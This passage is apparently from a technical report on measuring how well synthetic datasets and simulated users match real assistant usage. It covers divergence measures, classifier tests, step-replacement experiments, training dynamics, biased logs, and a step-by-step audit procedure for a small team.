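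To check the rule, two people and two language models judged 600 pairs of texts. For the rope, they found 77% of the pairs within ε clearly similar, and 23% of those further apart. For fan fiction, only 32% of the pairs within ε clearly shared events, and 43% clearly shared a style. The rule therefore works better for short answers than for stories. Like other measures based on embeddings, it can also miss differences in wording.

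These scores can't be interpreted without the human baseline. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (2023) reports that when data have many dimensions, as embeddings do, two generators equally far from the real data can get very different precision and recall. Another weakness of the fan fiction comparison is that the models wrote complete stories on request, while the human texts were excerpts from a fan fiction site.

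### Measuring the mix

Precision and recall don't depend on how often each kind of request occurs. In the three-domain example, calendar, media and health requests all appear in both the dataset and real use, so at the level of domains both scores are 100%, even though health is badly under-represented.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the shares into account. If P(c) is the share of category c in real use and Q(c) is its share in the dataset, there are two versions:

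forward KL = Σ P(c) ln [P(c) / Q(c)]

backward KL = Σ Q(c) ln [Q(c) / P(c)]

Each is zero if the shares are identical. Forward KL weights each category by real use, so it is large when the dataset has too little of something users often do. Backward KL weights each category by its share in the dataset, so it is large when the dataset has a lot of something users rarely do. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For the three domains:

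| Domain | Real use | Dataset | Forward term | Backward term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 40% | 63.3% | −0.184 | 0.291 |
| Media | 20% | 30% | −0.081 | 0.122 |
| Health | 40% | 6.7% | 0.717 | −0.119 |
| Total | | | 0.45 | 0.29 |

Health accounts for all of the forward divergence, since its term is the only positive one. Calendar contributes most to the backward divergence. These terms are more useful to a developer than the totals because they show which domains to correct.

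Forward KL is infinite if the dataset lacks a category that occurs in real use. Suppose 5% of real requests are corrections and the dataset has none. The term for corrections is then 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0), which is infinite. It would still be infinite if corrections made up only one request in a million.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small count to every category, but the resulting divergence depends on the count chosen. Adding one example to each category of the 18,000-example dataset makes the term for corrections about 0.34 nats, while adding a hundredth of an example makes it about 0.57. It is clearer to list the empty categories separately and calculate the divergence for the rest.

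Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing both sets of shares with their average, M:

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to ln 2 (about 0.69) and is 0.08 for the three domains. Splitting the domains into finer categories can raise this value but never lower it, so values should be compared only when they use the same categories.

### Twenty-four simulators and real users

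Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, applied these measures to simulated users. Their reference sample was 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. Twenty-four simulators then pursued these users' goals, as summarized by a language model, in conversations with another assistant.

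The comparison has three steps:

1. A language model describes the user's behaviour in each conversation, without naming the subject. The description covers six facets: requests, responses to the assistant, background information, communication style, and two standard ways of classifying what each message does, such as informing or confirming.
2. A program turns the descriptions into embeddings and sorts them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
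3. The program calculates the share of real and simulated conversations in each cluster, and the divergence between the two sets of shares.

As a baseline, Mehri and colleagues matched each real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the reference sample for this baseline and some of the simulators:

| Users | Coding | Writing |
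|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

On coding, the best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was almost nine times as far from the reference sample as other real users were. UserLM-8b scored best on writing, but its developers trained it on WildChat data that overlap with the test conversations. The best simulator without this advantage scored 0.466.

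The size of the gap depends on what the program compares. These are the results for coding when the embeddings represent the text itself instead of a description of behaviour:

| Simulator | Whole conversation | User's messages | Description of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.054 | 0.070 | 0.248 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.042 | 0.071 | 0.427 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.170 | 0.160 | 0.349 |

The simulators received the goals of real users, so their conversations were bound to cover the same subjects as the real ones. Embeddings of raw text mainly reflect the subject, which hides differences in behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks more realistic than UserLM-8b when the program compares text, but less realistic when it compares behaviour. A developer who generates requests from real users' goals could also miss differences in behaviour by comparing only the text.

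To check the clusters, Mehri and colleagues showed 15 graduate students three descriptions at a time, two from one cluster and one from another. The students picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, while guessing would have been right 33% of the time. This shows that each cluster groups similar descriptions, but the students did not see the conversations, so they could not judge whether the descriptions were accurate.

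The clusters also show which behaviours a simulator gets wrong. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced terse, businesslike messages and authoritative commands, and it overproduced greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. Combining dissimilar simulators sometimes helped. A random mixture of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 0.226 on coding, better than either alone.

Part of the gap may arise because real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulators to a Qwen model, and people respond to what an assistant says. The published KL figures are also not comparable with the 0.45 and 0.29 of the three-domain example, because they are not on the same scale as the Jensen–Shannon figures, perhaps as a result of smoothing. Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL divergences, yet the published value does for every simulator in the main results.

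### Can a classifier tell real from synthetic?

A developer can use a classifier to look for differences between real and synthetic examples without a list of categories. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The developer mixes equal numbers of real and synthetic examples, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and tests it on the rest. If the real and synthetic examples come from the same distribution, accuracy should be close to 50%.

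With n test examples, chance alone gives the accuracy a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 2.5 percentage points for 400 examples. An accuracy of 55% or more would then occur by chance only about 2% of the time. With 40,000 test examples, even 50.6% would be strong evidence of a difference, though the difference would hardly matter.

Classifiers can often tell synthetic data from real data with high accuracy. A simple one correctly labelled 91% to 99.6% of Mehri and colleagues' descriptions as real or simulated. But the differences a classifier detects may not affect the assistant. If every synthetic request ended with a full stop and no real one did, a classifier could reach 100% accuracy by checking the punctuation, yet the assistant might handle both kinds equally well.

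Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, found a similar contrast with pictures of big cats and bears. They had four image generators recreate real photographs from written descriptions. A classifier could tell the real pictures from the generated ones almost perfectly. But when they trained 90 ordinary networks to recognise the animals using only generated pictures, the networks that made fewer errors on generated pictures also tended to make fewer on real ones. For one generator, this relationship explained 92% of the variation in errors.

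Real test data is still necessary despite this result. Odunlami and colleagues also trained a network on correctly labelled generated pictures and wrongly labelled real ones. It misclassified up to 0.5% of the generated pictures and 99.25% of the real ones. Ordinary training would almost never produce such a network, but a test on generated pictures alone could not rule one out. Similarly, testing an assistant only on synthetic requests cannot rule out failures involving behaviour that the generator misses.

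Low classifier accuracy doesn't prove that a dataset is good either. The classifier may be too weak or have too few examples. Zerhoudi and colleagues' classifier, for instance, failed to detect a simulator that some readers could distinguish from people. The generator may also have copied its reference sample. *Generative Augmentation of Imbalanced Flight Records for Flight Diversion Prediction* (2026) checks for copying by measuring the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest real one and comparing it with the usual distance between real records.

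The classifier can help a developer tell whether a difference matters. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) suggest taking the new examples that the classifier most confidently separates from the training data, labelling them correctly and testing the main model on them. For an assistant, these would be the real requests least like the synthetic ones. If the assistant handles them well, the difference is probably harmless; if not, reading them may show what the dataset lacks.

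### Replacing one step at a time

These comparisons can reveal a difference, but they cannot show which step caused it or how much correcting it would help. *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026) concludes that similarity to real data is not enough to predict how useful synthetic data are for training. A developer can measure a step's effect by replacing its output with real data, retraining the model and testing it on real requests. Herzig and Berant did this when they kept the queries and changed only the wording.

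| Step | Real counterpart | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of request structures | The mix in the reference sample | Templates, rephrasing model and filter |
| Slot values | Values from real requests | Operations and sentence patterns |
| Wording | Users' own sentences | Operations and arguments |
| Filter | People's judgments of the same rewordings | All the rewordings |
| Simulated user | A person with the same goal | Tools and assistant |

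The number of training examples should also stay the same across versions. Each version needs several training runs because scores can vary by several points between runs.

Replacing steps separately can underestimate a problem that two steps cause together. In this invented example, the figures are an assistant's accuracy on real requests:

| | Generated wording | Real wording |
|---|---|---|
| Generated mix | 60% | 64% |
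| Real mix | 66% | 78% |

Using real wording alone adds 4 points and using the real mix of requests alone adds 6, but using both adds 18. If many users type requests such as "ibuprofen 8am", replacing only the wording gives the dataset some of these fragments but few health requests, while replacing only the mix gives it many health requests but no fragments. The dataset contains enough health fragments for the assistant to learn from only when both are replaced.

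Developers of synthetic datasets more often test a step by removing it or replacing it with another automatic method. *CLI-Universe* (2026), which generates tasks for command-line agents, removes one component at a time and keeps the training recipe fixed. The most damaging removal lowered the trained model's score from 26.7 to 20.5. *ToolWeave* (2026) reports that accuracy fell to 7.5% when a simpler method replaced its planner for tool-calling conversations. Such tests identify the steps that most affect a benchmark score, but without real data for comparison, they cannot show which step makes the dataset differ from real use.

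A simulated user has to be compared with a live person. Replaying an old conversation is cheaper, but the recorded user can't react to what the new assistant says. *PersonaForge* (2026) compared training on replayed messages with training on its own simulated users, who could react. Training on simulated users raised the overall score by 4.7 points more than training on replayed messages, and the task completion score by 8.5 points more. A team that treated replayed messages as a substitute for live users could wrongly conclude that simulated users were more useful than people.

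The results may also depend on which model learns from the data. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), a small Qwen model gained most from text it generated itself and least from text from a different model family. A team should therefore retrain the model it plans to release rather than a cheaper substitute.

### What individual examples teach

Retraining shows the effect of a whole dataset. Training dynamics, the record of how a model's answer to each example changes during training, can show which examples it learns easily. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, used three measures:

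- Confidence is the average probability that the model assigns to the correct answer over the course of training.
- Variability is the standard deviation of that probability.
- Correctness is how often the model's answer is right.

Suppose a model assigns the correct answer a probability of 30%, 80%, 40% and 90% after each of four rounds of training. Confidence is then 60% and variability is about 25 percentage points. An example with high variability is ambiguous. One with low variability is easy if confidence is high and hard if confidence is low.

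Lago and colleagues compared human-written examples with examples from several open language models. On sentiment and emotion classification, most of the synthetic datasets were easier to learn than the human ones but less useful. A sentiment classifier trained on human examples classified 58.1% of human test sentences correctly, while those trained on complete synthetic datasets reached at most 43.0%. Even the easy human examples trained a good classifier, which was generally not true of the easy synthetic ones.

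Prompting for ambiguous examples had no consistent effect on these measures, so a developer who prompts a generator for difficult requests should check that it produced them.

Difficult examples are not always valuable. In parsing, where each word is linked to the word it depends on, synthetic examples were much harder to learn than human ones, probably because the language models had annotated them badly. The difficulty of synthetic examples also varied more with the model being trained. A team building an assistant could compare the measures for real and synthetic requests that call for the same operation. If the synthetic requests are mostly easy and the real ones are not, adding more synthetic requests like them will probably teach the model little. If many of the synthetic requests are hard, the team should check their labels.

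### When the reference sample misleads

A reference sample from a product's logs describes its current users and leaves out people who gave up on it or never tried it. WildChat has a related problem. Mehri and colleagues, who used only its English conversations, point out that people reached its chatbot through a site popular with software developers.

A product's failures can also distort its logs. Suppose the three-domain assistant handles health so badly that users stop making 70% of their health requests. The logs would then contain about 56% calendar, 28% media and 17% health requests. Compared with these logs, the synthetic dataset has a forward KL of 0.06 nats instead of 0.45. The dataset appears to match real use because users have stopped making many of the requests the assistant handled badly. Wording may change too, as people who keep using an assistant learn which phrases it understands.

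Complaints, abandoned conversations and interviews with former users can reveal some of the missing requests. A new product has no logs, so its team has to rely on prototype tests or on logs from a similar product. People in a prototype test often work from a list of tasks, which makes their mix of requests artificial even if the wording is their own.

Even when logs exist, privacy limits access to them. Some companies must delete customers' text within weeks, which may be too soon for a careful audit. A company could train a generator on the private text under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result. *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2022) takes this approach and uses precision and recall to compare the output with the original text. However, this limit is most likely to remove the rarest ways of talking, so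 the output is a poor reference for finding them. A company could instead run the audit where the logs are stored and release only the counts, leaving out any category with very few people.

A synthetic dataset should sometimes differ from the reference sample. For example, a team may want more emergencies or hostile messages than users send, because mistakes in those cases can do serious harm. The team can still use the comparison to check that such differences are deliberate.

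### An audit for a small team

A small team could proceed as follows:

1. Collect about 600 real requests from as many people as possible. Set half aside for the final test, and keep each person's requests in the same half.
2. Label the other 300 by domain, operation, style and variety of English, with a separate label for anything outside the schema. A behaviour that makes up 1% of use has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 independent requests.
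3. List the categories that appear in the real requests but not in the dataset, then calculate the divergence for the rest. Split the real requests at random and compare the two halves to see how much divergence chance alone produces.
4. Train a simple classifier to tell real requests from synthetic ones, and read the real requests that it identifies most confidently. Use only requests that were not in its training data.
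5. Run the assistant on those requests and on a random selection of other real ones. If it does equally well on both, the differences that the classifier found are probably not urgent.
6. If it does worse, use the lineage records to choose a step to replace. Replace that step, retrain the model several times and compare the results with those of the original dataset.
7. Test the corrected model on the 300 requests set aside, and report accuracy for each domain and style as well as overall. If a category has only a handful of requests, collect more before drawing a conclusion about it.
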